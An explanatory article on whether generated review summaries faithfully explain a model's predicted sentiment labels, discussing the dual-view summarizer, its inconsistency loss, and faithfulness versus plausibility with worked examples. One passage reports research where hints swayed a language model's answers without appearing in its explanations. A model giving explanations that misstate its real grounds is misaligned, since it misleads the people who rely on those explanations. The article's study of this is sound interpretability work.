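# Agreement between generated summaries and predicted sentiment labels as a test of faithful explanation

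## Reviews, summaries and sentiment labels

Sentiment classification sorts a piece of writing by the attitude it expresses, for instance into "positive" and "negative", or into ratings from one to five stars. Review summarization condenses a product review into a line or so. From 2018 on, researchers trained single neural networks to do both for the same review. With such a network, a person can look to the summary to find out why the model gave its label. A text offered as the reason for a model's prediction is called a *rationale*, and a generated summary can serve as one.

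*A Unified Dual-view Model for Review Summarization and Sentiment Classification* (Chan, Chen and King, 2020) begins with a review of some small flexible bowls. The reviewer likes the bright colors and mostly uses the bowls for salad dressing with the kids' vegetable sticks. But the bases are too small and the bowls tip over, which is a bigger problem with soy sauce than with ketchup. The summary, "very colorful and handy, but tippy and smaller than expected", contains two points of praise and two complaints, and the rating is 3 stars out of 5, the middle of the scale.

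People wrote the reviews and summaries and assigned the ratings. A model in this line of research gets only the review and must generate the summary and rating. The rating recorded in the data is called the *gold label*, and the class that the model outputs is called the *predicted label*.

### The Amazon data

The bowl review comes from McAuley's *Amazon product data*, a collection of 142.8 million Amazon reviews from May 1996 to July 2014. Each record includes the review text, the star rating and a field named "summary", which contains the headline that the customer wrote for the review. Amazon today asks customers to choose the stars, then add a headline that summarizes their experience, then write the review. According to Marketplace Pulse, in *Amazon Replaces "Reviews" with "Ratings"*, customers had to write a title and a review until Amazon introduced one-click ratings in 2019, so ratings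 in the collection normally have headlines.

The same reviewer gives the stars and writes the headline, based on one opinion of the product, so the two tend to agree. A model that imitates both well will also tend to produce matching pairs.

Headlines vary in how much opinion they carry. McAuley's sample record is a five-star review of a hymn book, but its headline, "Heavenly Highway Hymns", expresses no opinion. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2018), who used the same collection in *A Hierarchical End-to-End Model for Jointly Improving Text Summarization and Sentiment Classification*, call both the reviews and the summaries informal and noisy. Chan and colleagues cleaned the data somewhat by dropping summaries of fewer than four words and reviews of fewer than 16 or more than 800 words. Their Sports & Outdoors set has 201,714 reviews, compared with 296,337 in McAuley's subset for that category.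 Its reviews average 108 words and its summaries 6.7, so the ten-word bowl headline is long.

The ratings lean heavily to one side. In the Sports training data they fall out as follows:

| Gold label | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews | 3.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 22.9% | 60.8% |

Five-star reviews are also common outside sporting goods. They make up 51.5% to 60.6% of the other three sets that Chan and colleagues used (films, toys and household goods), and about 2.2 million of the roughly 3.5 million reviews in *Deep Learning Sentiment Analysis of Amazon.com Reviews and Ratings* (2019).

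Plain accuracy overstates how well a model performs on such data. Ma and colleagues report 73.2% accuracy for their model on sports reviews, but a program that always answered "5 stars" would be right 60.8% of the time on the Sports distribution. Chan and colleagues instead use the macro F1 score, which combines precision (for example, how many of the reviews the model labels 3 really are 3s) with recall (how many of the real 3s the model finds) and gives each of the five classes equal weight, however rare. The always-5 program would score about 15% on this measure.

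The lean toward high ratings also makes text and label agree more often by chance. If two programs each drew a rating at random from the distribution above, independently of the review and each other, they would still match about 43% of the time, nearly always on 4 or 5 stars.

### How a model produces a label and a text

A *classifier* takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers also return a *probability distribution*, which has one number for each class, adding up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through an example for film reviews. Their classifier uses six features of the text, including the number of positive words and of negative words. It multiplies each feature by a weight (2.5 for positive words, −5.0 for negative ones), adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. A mixed review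 of a hokey but enjoyable film gets 0.70 for positive and 0.30 for negative, so the predicted label is "positive". For the bowls, a plausible distribution over one to five stars would be 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05, and the predicted label would be 3.

The film classifier's weights and features fully explain how it arrived at 0.70, so nobody needs a written rationale for it. The neural networks that summarize reviews have millions of weights, and none is labeled with a readable phrase such as "tips over". This is much of the reason a readable text next to the label is appealing.

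The networks of 2018 to 2020 were mostly *recurrent*, meaning that they process a text one word at a time. At each word, the network computes a *hidden state*, a list of numbers, from the current word and the previous hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, describe the hidden state as a form of memory because it carries forward information from earlier words. The hidden state after "bright colors are nice" differs from the one after "my complaint is", and the difference can affect every later step.

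An *encoder* is the part of a network that converts the review into hidden states, one for each word, and a *decoder* is the part that generates the summary. At each step, the decoder computes a new hidden state from its previous state and the last word of the summary so far. It then combines this state with a weighted average of the encoder's states and outputs a probability distribution over the next word. After "very colorful and handy, but", a good decoder will put most of the probability on words that can begin a complaint. Choosing the next word is therefore also classification, with tens of thousands of classes instead of five.

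The decoder of Chan and colleagues can also copy words from the review. This suits the data, because 58.5% of the words in the Sports summaries occur in the reviews they summarize. In the bowl headline, "colorful" comes from the review, but "tippy" does not appear in the part they print, which has "tip over very easily" instead. "Handy" does appear, but the reviewer uses it to describe stainless steel bowls that the family also owns.

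Before training, the network's outputs are useless. Training needs a *loss function*, a formula that turns the model's errors into a single number. For labels, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the gold label. If the model puts 0.50 on three stars for the bowls, the loss is 0.69. At 0.80 it would be 0.22, and at 0.10 it would be 2.30. The *gradient* gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002, the training program lowers that weight a little. It adjusts all the weights this way at once, then repeats with the next batch of reviews.

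Ma and colleagues train one network to write summaries and predict sentiment labels, using the summary loss plus half the label loss. The total falls as the model's headline gets closer to the reviewer's headline and its rating gets closer to the reviewer's rating, but it includes no term for why the model gave the rating.

*Teacher forcing* is a shortcut for training the decoder, which Jurafsky and Martin define by the rule that the model always gets the correct history. Suppose the decoder has reached "very colorful and" and gives the highest probability to "cheap", where the reviewer wrote "handy". The loss records the error, but the training program feeds "handy" into the next step. Once the model is in use, there is no reviewer's headline to draw on, so "cheap" goes into the next step and everything after builds on it. Chan and colleagues point out that the decoder's hidden states therefore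 represent the human summary during training but accumulate the model's own errors afterwards, which matters for any classifier that takes those states as input.

One more quantity is necessary for comparing two classifiers. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution Q lies from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · log( P(k) / Q(k) ),

where the sum runs over the classes k. Take P to be the film classifier's 0.70 positive and 0.30 negative. If Q is the same, the divergence is 0. If Q is 0.10 and 0.90, it is 1.03 (with natural logarithms). If Q is 0.90 and 0.10, it is 0.15: both distributions yield the label "positive", yet the divergence is not zero, because the probabilities differ. The order counts too. Exchanging P and Q in the case of 0.10 and 0.90 gives 0.79 instead of 1.03.

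### Three arrangements

A model that outputs a label and a text can connect them in different ways. In the diagram an arrow means "is an input to":

```
In parallel:   review → shared states → label
               review → shared states → text

Label first:   review → label
               review + label → text

Text first:    review → text
               review + text → label
```

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly divides models into those that predict and then explain, those that explain and then predict, and those that do both jointly. Sun's joint group is broader than the parallel arrangement here because it includes any model that generates the label and explanation within a shared framework.

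In the parallel arrangement, the hidden states for the bowl review go to a classifier, which outputs 3, and separately to a decoder, which outputs the headline. Neither output is used to produce the other, so any agreement between them comes from the shared states and from training. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, built a model of this type for questions of common sense and logic rather than reviews. A word placed before the input determines whether the network outputs an answer or an explanation, and the two losses count equally in training. The dual-view model of Chan and colleagues also takes its final label from the encoder's states while the decoder writes the summary, but it adds a second classifier on the decoder's states to bring the label and summary into closer agreement.

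When the label comes first, the text generator receives the 3 along with the review and can fit its wording to that label. It can do the same for a wrong label. If the classifier had output 5 for the bowls, the generator might well have written about lovely colors and left out the tipping. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) observes that when a language model always chooses the most likely next word, an explanation that comes after the label does not affect the label.

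When the text comes first, it can affect the label because the classifier receives it as input, but the classifier also receives the review and may rely mostly on that. Some designs fall in between. Ma and colleagues treat the rating as a further summary of the summary and put their classifier on top of the decoder. This resembles a text-first design, except that the classifier receives the numbers inside the encoder and decoder rather than the finished words of the headline. Hase and colleagues tested another hybrid, which writes a separate explanation for every possible answer and then scores the answers with their explanations attached. For the bowls, that would mean five explanations, one for each star rating, including four for ratings the model then rejects.

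Large language models have since replaced recurrent networks. These newer models are networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and people direct them with written instructions. In its August 2026 release, the field's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), covers large language models throughout its first volume and moves recurrent networks to chapter 14, in the second. Large language models also use hidden states, probability distributions, losses and gradients.

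The three arrangements are also possible with large language models. Researchers can attach a classifier to the model's hidden states, as in the parallel case, or word the instruction so that the label comes before or after the text. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) ran Qwen2.5-72B in both orders. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, did the same with ChatGPT on film reviews. In one set of prompts, the model had to score every word of the review between −1 and 1 before giving its label, and in the other it gave the label first.

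Huang and colleagues also give an example in which ChatGPT explained its label without being told to. Asked whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive or negative, it answered that the review was positive and cited "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth" as signs of admiration. The label is right and the explanation agrees with it, but "Middle-earth" is the story's setting and would appear just as readily in a negative review.

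The bowls raise the same difficulty less obviously. Suppose a model outputs 3 stars together with the headline about colorful, tippy bowls. It may have chosen 3 because the small bases offset the bright colors, or because phrases such as "my complaint is" and "that's ok" often accompany three-star ratings in the training data. In the second case, the headline omits what mattered. The output would be identical either way, so a match between the headline and the rating doesn't show which explanation is right. Chan and colleagues don't claim that their summaries explain the labels. Anyone who wants to use them as rationales has to ask how faithful they are, meaning how well they reflect what actually led the model to its prediction.

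## What a mismatch between summary and label shows

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation is to people. Training a text generator on human-written explanations teaches it to write convincingly but doesn't guarantee that its text matches what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation is the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

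A summary is *factually consistent* if the review supports everything in it. To test *label agreement*, a person or a separate classifier reads only the summary and assigns a star rating, called the *explanation-based label*. The summary agrees with the predicted label if the two labels match. *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations* (Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski, 2023) calls label agreement coherence.

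*On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems* (Xie, McAuley and Majumder, 2022) gives an example in which the explanation agrees with the predicted rating but gives the wrong reason. A customer gives five stars because of "great service", and the model predicts five stars with the explanation "great cookies". The customer never mentioned cookies, and cookies may not have affected the predicted rating either.

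All four properties can come apart for the bowls. Suppose again that a classifier outputs 3 stars because of the stock phrase "that's ok". Here are four texts that could appear next to the 3:

| Text | Faithful | Plausible | Factually consistent | Agrees with the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The review contains the phrase 'that's ok'" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Bright, but they tip over" | no | yes | yes | yes |
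| "Bright, but they crack in the dishwasher" | no | yes | no | yes |
| "Bright, stain-free, and steadier inside out" | no | no | yes | no |

The last text draws only on the reviewer's statements that food doesn't seem to discolor the bowls and that flipping them inside out gives them a wider base. It leaves out the complaint, so it reads like a 4- or 5-star review.

A reader who has the review and the label can fill in every column except the first, which depends on what happened inside the classifier. We know that here only because the example stipulates it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. But people can easily see a mismatch between text and label. If a mismatch proved unfaithfulness, outsiders could use it to catch at least some unfaithful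 explanations.

### Reading a summary as a rationale

Chan and colleagues treat the summary and the label as two descriptions of the review. They check whether the two agree and count a mismatch against the model. Their reason is that a summary should have the same sentiment as the review.

If we treat the summary of the bowl review as a rationale, it has to include whatever affected the classifier, even a stock phrase that no summary would normally mention. A good summary only has to cover the reviewer's main opinions, which may have had no effect on the classifier.

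The usual way of scoring summaries is then no longer informative. Chan and colleagues use ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with the customer's headline, but that headline at best explains the customer's own rating. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) omit BLEU, a similar overlap score, from *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* because such scores measure neither plausibility nor faithfulness.

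Wiegreffe and colleagues also argue that any rationale must at least be tied, implicitly or explicitly, to the model's prediction, and that it should depend on the predicted label as well as the input. Their example is a collection of texts annotated for several tasks. A generator given only the text will write the same rationale for every task. If one classifier predicted the star rating from the bowl review and another predicted whether the reviewer has children, "Bright, but they tip over" couldn't be the reason for both predictions.

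Producing the label and the text with one network doesn't guarantee that the two are linked. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network could learn both tasks well without relying on shared information. To test for a link, they perturb the input and check whether the label and rationale are affected in similar ways.

A label and a summary can disagree even when they respond to the same changes in the review. Suppose a decoder always writes headlines that are a star or two too harsh. With the full bowl review, the model outputs 3 and "flimsy, tippy junk". With the complaint deleted, it outputs 5 and "decent little bowls". Deleting the complaint made both outputs more positive, but neither pair matches. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make the general point that a model could use shared parameters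 while giving contradictory answers. So a mismatch doesn't show that the label and summary came from separate computations. An objection to the summary has to be that it misreports the grounds for the label.

### The argument from mismatch

Suppose the model outputs 3 stars for the bowls with the headline "perfect bowls, my kids love them". The argument that this headline is unfaithful has three premises and a conclusion:

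1. A faithful explanation reports what the prediction rested on.
2. What carried the prediction to a label counts in favor of that label.
3. A text that reads as a different label does not report grounds of that kind.
4. So the text is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg find a similar argument in the research they survey, that an interpretation is unfaithful if it results in a different decision from the model's. They trace it to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The argument here needs only half of that assumption, that the same reasoning applied to the same review gives the same label. This is hard to deny for a deterministic classifier. Inferring faithfulness from agreement would require the other half, that the same label implies the same reasoning, which is far more doubtful.

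Premise 1 follows from the definition of faithfulness, except that a headline of a few words can't report everything that happened in a large network. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation is an approximation. They call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. Premise 1 is therefore best read as requiring a faithful headline to give the main grounds for the output. The conclusion then becomes that the headline is a poor account of why the model output 3.

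Premise 2 is trivially true in one sense, because the features the classifier responded to in the review together made 3 the most probable label. Individual features may have counted against the predicted label, as the negative words did in Jurafsky and Martin's film example, so the premise has to be about the combined effect of all the features.

But "counts in favor" then means only that something raised a label's probability, while premise 3 is about how a text reads to a person. The argument works only if whatever makes the classifier more likely to predict a label also looks to a reader like a reason for that label.

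#### Spurious cues

A *spurious cue* is a feature that accompanies a label in the training data without being a reason for it. Suppose satisfied customers often mention one small quibble, so that "my complaint is" appears mostly in five-star reviews. A classifier trained on these reviews might output 5 for the bowls because of that phrase. The text "the reviewer has a complaint" would then be a fairly faithful explanation of the prediction, but it would disagree with the label, because most people who read it would guess 1 or 2 stars.

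Models do pick up cues of this general kind. Parcalabescu and Frank describe experiments in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) inserted a suggested answer into a language model's prompt, or arranged the worked examples so that the answer was always (A). These hints could influence the model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank also describe systems trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which could answer correctly from the second sentence alone because of a bias in the training data. A sentiment classifier learns from data in much the same way, though neither case involves sentiment.

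The best reply is that "the reviewer has a complaint" leaves out half of the explanation. The classifier output 5 because the review contains a certain phrase and because that phrase is associated with five stars. If the text instead says "contains 'my complaint is', which occurs mostly in five-star reviews", a reader will assign 5 and the mismatch will disappear. An explanation that includes the link from cue to label will agree with the label no matter how unreasonable the cue is.

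The reply works for complete explanations, but most texts aren't complete. A tool that lists the words a classifier relied on might well print "complaint" next to a 5. The objection still has little force for review summaries, because the decoder learns to write from customers' headlines, which are about products and not about phrases in training data. If it writes "tippy and too small" next to a 5, the headline is unfaithful even though the classifier relied on a spurious cue, because it describes the bowls' faults and the classifier responded to a turn of phrase.

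#### Readers and mixed reviews

Premise 3 depends on someone reading the text correctly. "Smaller than expected" is a complaint about a bowl but could be praise for a folding umbrella. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite "A woman is not a person", a rationale from a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. It could support opposite answers depending on the sentences it came with.

They also measured how much accuracy drops when a model sees the rationale without the original input. On one set of commonsense questions, a model that read human-written rationales and the answer choices picked the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for a model that also read the question. On the sentence dataset the difference was only about one point, probably because the annotators had instructions to write rationales that made sense on their own. Customers' headlines also appear apart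 from the review text, but nobody tells customers to write headlines that show their rating, and some headlines, such as "Heavenly Highway Hymns", don't show it.

Readers also need a rule for what counts as a match. Raczyński and colleagues had two people judge whether generated explanations fitted predicted ratings. For 1 or 5 stars, the text had to be wholly negative or wholly positive, respectively. For 2 or 4, it could also mention a minor point on the other side. For 3, they accepted neutral, mildly slanted and mixed texts, as well as texts that didn't reveal the writer's opinion. The annotators agreed on 92% of 100 examples, and on 96% after discussing their differences and clarifying the rules.

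So trained readers can apply such rules consistently, though this doesn't settle which rules are right. Chan and colleagues print an output that pairs a predicted label of 2 with the summary "worst toaster i have ever owned", and they count it as inconsistent. The rules of Raczyński and colleagues would accept it, since they allow a wholly negative text for 2 stars. Chan and colleagues also print a 5 paired with "ice cream maker", which expresses no opinion. Premise 3 holds for that summary because it reports no grounds for a 5, but the summary doesn't contradict the label.

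Possible misreading is a much bigger problem for small gaps between summary and label than for large ones. A label of 5 next to "worst toaster i have ever owned" would be hard to explain as a misreading, but a label of 2 next to the same words is weak evidence of anything.

A mismatch is harder to interpret when the review is mixed. Suppose the classifier output 3 for the bowls because the bright colors partly made up for the tipping, and the headline is "lovely bright colors". That headline suggests 5 stars, but the colors did affect the prediction, and without them the label might have been 2.

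Human data contain many mismatched pairs. Raczyński and colleagues examined 200 pairs of ratings and reference explanations from each of three datasets (Yelp, Amazon films and TripAdvisor) and found only 70% to 74% of them coherent. The dataset builders had used a heuristic to extract the explanations from customers' reviews. A single sentence can differ in tone from the rest of its review, since a customer may love a restaurant and still complain about the parking. The sentence and the rating are then both sincere, but the mistake is to present that sentence as the reason for the overall rating.

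One can reply that "lovely bright colors" still fails to explain the 3-star label. It explains why the label isn't lower, but a reader who sees 3 stars next to pure praise will want to know what was wrong with the bowls. If we measure faithfulness by degree, the headline is more faithful than one about something that had no effect on the classifier, and less faithful than "bright, but they tip over". The mismatch shows that something is missing or wrong, but not which.

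One mismatch is also weak evidence about the model's other outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation method may be faithful enough for some kinds of input and not for others. A model whose summaries drop one side of mixed reviews might still explain its labels faithfully when a review is all praise.

### When the summary is right and the label is wrong

Suppose next that the customer gave the bowls 3 stars, the classifier outputs 5, and the decoder writes "bright, but they tip over". The headline is fine as a summary because it is factually consistent with the review and reads as a 3. But it fails as a rationale for the 5 because it includes a serious complaint without indicating what outweighed it.

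Chan and colleagues give examples of output from one of the models they compared, Ma and colleagues' network modified to copy words from the review. For a toaster review, the model's summary was identical to the customer's headline, but the model predicted 2 stars where the customer gave 1. For another product, the customer wrote "best for side/stomach sleepers" and gave 5 stars, while the model wrote "good for side/stomach sleepers" and predicted 3.

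Whether such pairs count as agreement depends on which label the text has to match. For the bowls, with a gold label of 3, the possibilities include these:

| Predicted label | Summary reads as | Matches gold label | Matches predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 5 | no | no |
| 5 | 3 | yes | no |
| 5 | 5 | no | yes |

Checking a summary against the predicted label gives the same result as checking it against the correct label whenever the prediction is correct. When the prediction is wrong, a summary that reads as a single label can match at most one of them. The model of Ma and colleagues predicts the wrong label for more than a quarter of sports reviews.

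A rationale should be judged against the predicted label, since that is what it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using gold labels at all in tests of faithfulness. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as correct ones, and gold labels reflect people's views of what the model *should* have done, which pushes the test toward plausibility. The headline in the third row of the table would get full marks against the gold label for explaining a prediction that the model never made. In the last row, "great colorful bowls" next to a 5 would fail, although it might accurately indicate that the classifier had missed the complaint.

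Wiegreffe and colleagues faced this problem. They scored rationales by how much they helped a second model find the gold answer, because heavy noise made the first model's own predictions unusable. On one set of commonsense questions, human-written rationales raised the second model's accuracy by about 21 points, while generated ones lowered it by about 6. They acknowledge that such a low score could mean either that the rationales were bad or that they argued competently for wrong answers.

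In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) argue that any measure of how well rationales fit predicted labels should be unaffected by whether the predictions are correct. (This is Aaron Chan, not the Chan of the dual-view model.) They tested four measures using the predicted label itself as the rationale, since nothing could fit the label better. Three of the measures scored the rationale by how much it helped a second model predict the first model's label. The fourth used the first model itself to predict the label. A measure that worked properly would give about the same score for correct and incorrect predictions.

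With a second model trained on gold labels, the two scores differed by 20 to 28 points across three datasets. When it was trained on predicted labels instead, they differed by 23 to 33 points. The difference fell to between 2 and 6 points only when Chan, Nie and colleagues used predicted labels and also left out pretraining, the earlier training on large amounts of other text. This is probably because pretraining already gives the second model a good deal of information about the correct answers, so its judgments still reflect the gold label. People could be influenced in a similar way. Someone who has read the bowl review and settled on 3 stars may also give its headline a 3 when the headline reads as a 4, which is a good reason to have readers judge the headline alone.

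### Is agreement necessary for a useful explanation?

Raczyński and colleagues call coherence "a necessary condition for an explanation to be useful". They work on recommender systems, which predict how a user would rate something and can generate a sentence to explain the prediction. One system predicted 2 stars out of 5 for a film and gave the explanation "it 's a fun movie". A user deciding whether to watch the film can't learn from this why the predicted rating is low, or tell whether to believe the rating or the explanation. For that user, coherence is necessary, or nearly so.

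A summary that doesn't match the predicted label can still be useful. A shopper who sees 5 stars next to "bright, but they tip over" is warned that the 5 may be a mistake. A developer who sees 5 stars next to "the reviewer has a complaint" may have found a spurious cue, and would have learned less from a matching summary. Raczyński and colleagues object that mismatched explanations undermine users' trust in the system, but some loss of trust is appropriate when the label is wrong.

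An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because they would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached any prediction.

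The annotation rules also don't fully fit the claim. Suppose a classifier outputs 5 because the bright colors easily outweighed a slight disappointment about size. "Gorgeous colors, slightly small" would be a faithful and useful explanation, but it would fail the test for 5 stars because it isn't wholly positive. The test for 3 stars is very easy to pass. "These are bowls" would count as coherent because it doesn't show what the writer thought of them.

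## The dual-view model and its inconsistency loss

The dual-view model of Chan and colleagues adds a penalty to a design from two years earlier. In 2018, Ma and colleagues put a sentiment classifier on top of a summarizer and trained both together, but their training loss did not compare the two outputs. They expected each task to help the other. They thought a summary's sentiment would be easier to classify because a summary drops redundant and misleading material, and that training on star ratings would steer the summarizer toward the sentiment of the review.

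### The 2018 model

Ma and colleagues use a *bidirectional* encoder. It reads the review in both directions and adds the two hidden states for each word, so the state for "tip" in the bowl review reflects the words on both sides. At each step of the headline, the decoder forms two weighted averages of these states. The *summary vector* determines the next word, while the *sentiment vector* goes to the classifier. Each has its own trainable weights, because the summarizer should focus on phrases that make the main points and the classifier on words like "great" and "bad". In the samples they print, the sentiment weights do fall mostly on single words, such as "comfortable" in a complaint that a mattress is "too narrow to be comfortable".

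After the last word of the headline, the model combines the sentiment vectors from all steps with the encoder's states by keeping the largest number in each position, an operation called *max pooling*. For example, it would reduce (0.2, 0.7), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.7). A small network converts the result into five probabilities, one for each star rating.

The training loss, L = L_s + 0.5 · L_c (the summary loss plus half the label loss), does not depend on whether the label and summary errors occur on the same review. Suppose model A mistakes the bowl review for a rave in both its label and its headline, and gets both right for a toaster review. Model B gets only the label wrong for the bowls and only the headline wrong for the toaster. If the errors are equally large, the two models have the same total loss, even though A's label and headline agree for both reviews and B's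 disagree for both.

Sharing layers doesn't prevent this, because the decoder and the classifier also have their own parameters. The decoder can give most weight to the bright colors while the classifier gives most weight to the tipping.

The link between headline and label may have been even weaker than the architecture suggests. Each sentiment vector is a weighted average of encoder states, with weights that add up to 1, so none of its values can exceed the largest encoder value in the same position. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each position, which is therefore always present in the encoder states. If the program followed the printed equations, the sentiment vectors had no effect on the label, and the classifier could have used the encoder states alone.

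The experimental evidence on this is mixed. When Ma and colleagues removed the separate sentiment weights, accuracy on sports reviews fell from 73.2% to 72.0%, although the equations imply no change. The program may have computed more than the equations show. The drop could also be variation between training runs, since it amounts to only 12 of the 1,000 test reviews. Chan and colleagues later compared the 2018 model with a simpler one, Max, which pools only the encoder's states. On much larger test sets, the two models had almost the same macro F1 scores, as one would expect from the equations: 53.49 and 53.27 for sports, and 60.67 and 60.66 for films.

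Ma and colleagues also trained a network in which a summarizer and a classifier share only the encoder. On sports reviews, it did barely better than separate networks, with 72.1% accuracy against 71.9% and a ROUGE-1 score (which counts shared single words) of 15.75 against 15.70. Their full model reached 73.2% and 17.85. With only two classes, positive and negative, the full model's accuracy was 92.1%, which suggests that many of the five-class errors confuse neighboring ratings such as 4 and 5 stars. Ma and colleagues measured each task separately and did not count how often the headline and label matched.

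### Two routes to a label

The dual-view model has two sentiment classifiers, one on each side of the summarizer:

```
review → encoder states → source-view classifier  → label (the final output)
               ↓
         decoder states → summary
               ↓
         summary-view classifier → second label
```

The *source view* predicts a label from the encoded review, and the *summary view* predicts one from the decoder states that produce the summary. Both give a probability distribution over one to five stars.

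The encoder in Chan and colleagues' model has two layers of gated recurrent units, a common type of recurrent network. The second layer processes the first layer's output, and the model averages the outputs of both layers so that information from the first also reaches later stages directly. This produces one state for each word or punctuation mark in the review, up to 400 in total.

**Decoder.** The summary decoder can take its next word from a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words or copy it from the review. It computes a number p between 0 and 1 that divides the probability between these two sources:

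P(word) = p · P_vocabulary(word) + (1 − p) · (attention on that word in the review).

*Attention* here means the weights that the decoder gives to the words of the review at this step. Suppose the decoder has written "very", p is 0.6, the vocabulary part gives "colorful" a probability of 0.05, and half the attention is on "colorful" in the review. The total probability of "colorful" is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23. If the review doesn't contain "tippy", that word has to come from the vocabulary. The decoder can produce a rare brand name outside the vocabulary only by copying it from the review.

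The source-view classifier condenses the encoder's states into one vector in two passes. The first pass takes a weighted average of the states, using a trained query vector that is the same for every review. The second pass uses that average as its query, so the final weights depend on the particular review. A two-layer network converts the second average into the five probabilities.

**Summary-view classifier.** The other classifier has the same structure but its own weights, and it takes the decoder's states as input rather than the words of the finished summary. Each state helped to generate one word of the summary, so Chan and colleagues treat the states together as a representation of it.

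The final label comes from the source view because the summary view suffers from the decoder's own errors once the model is in use.

Four losses go into the training total:

L = 0.8 · L_summary + 0.1 · L_source + 0.1 · L_summary view + 0.1 · L_inconsistency.

L_summary is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the words in the customer's headline. L_source and L_summary view are the two classifiers' label losses, both measured against the gold label. The last term is new. Chan and colleagues tuned the weights on validation data, reviews set aside for this purpose. The weights add up to 1.1, but they don't need to add up to 1 because only their proportions affect where the minimum lies.

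The summary loss is by far the largest part of the total. If the decoder gave each of the ten words in the bowl headline a probability of 0.1, L_summary would be 23, or 18.4 after weighting. The label losses and the penalty are typically below 2 each before weighting. They can still affect training, which depends on how a loss changes with the model's parameters rather than on its size, but the decoder's main task is still to reproduce the customer's words.

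### The inconsistency loss

The *inconsistency loss* is the KL divergence between the distributions from the two views:

L_inconsistency = Σ P_source(k) · log( P_source(k) / P_summary(k) ),

where k runs over the five star ratings. Chan and colleagues expected the penalty to bring the sentiment information in the decoder's states closer to that in the encoder's, and so to produce summaries that match the review. They also expected the two classifiers to learn from each other.

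Suppose that for the bowls the source view favors 3 stars, while the summary view favors 2 because the decoder has dwelt on the tipping. The table gives each rating's contribution to the loss, first in the direction that Chan and colleagues use and then with the two distributions exchanged:

| Stars | Source view | Summary view | Contribution | Contribution, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.54 |
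| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The totals are in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. After weighting, the penalty adds 0.067 to the training loss.

The 3-star row contributes 0.66, almost the whole total, because the 0.21 for 4 stars roughly cancels the negative contributions for 1 and 2 stars. In the reversed direction, the rows for 1 and 2 stars dominate. Each direction multiplies the logarithms by the first distribution's probabilities, so the chosen loss is most sensitive to ratings with high probability in the source view. If the summary view's probability for 3 stars fell from 0.20 to 0.02 and the difference went to 2 stars, the loss would triple to 2.01.

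#### What each classifier is pushed to do

A classifier gives each rating a score, then converts the scores to probabilities, with higher scores producing higher probabilities. The gradient of the penalty determines which way training pushes each score. In the summary view, the push on a rating's score is the source view's probability minus the summary view's, which for 3 stars is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. In the source view, the push is the source view's probability times the difference between the total penalty and the logarithm of the ratio of the source view's probability to the summary view's. For 3 stars, this is 0.60 × (0.67 − 1.10) = −0.26.

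In the next table, a positive number means training raises the score. The last two columns assume the customer gave 3 stars. The source view's label loss has the same weight as the penalty, so their effects on the score can be added.

| Stars | Penalty on summary view | Penalty on source view | Label loss on source view | Both on source view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
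| 2 | −0.30 | +0.21 | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| 3 | +0.40 | −0.26 | +0.40 | +0.14 |
| 4 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| 5 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The penalty moves the summary view toward the source view, which is desirable here because the source view is right, but it also moves the source view toward the summary view. It cuts the source view's push toward the correct rating by about two thirds and raises its scores for 1 and 2 stars, which the label loss alone would have lowered. If the customer had given 2 stars, the same pull would have helped correct the source view. Each view can therefore pick up the other's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, and training relies on the gold labels to distinguish them.

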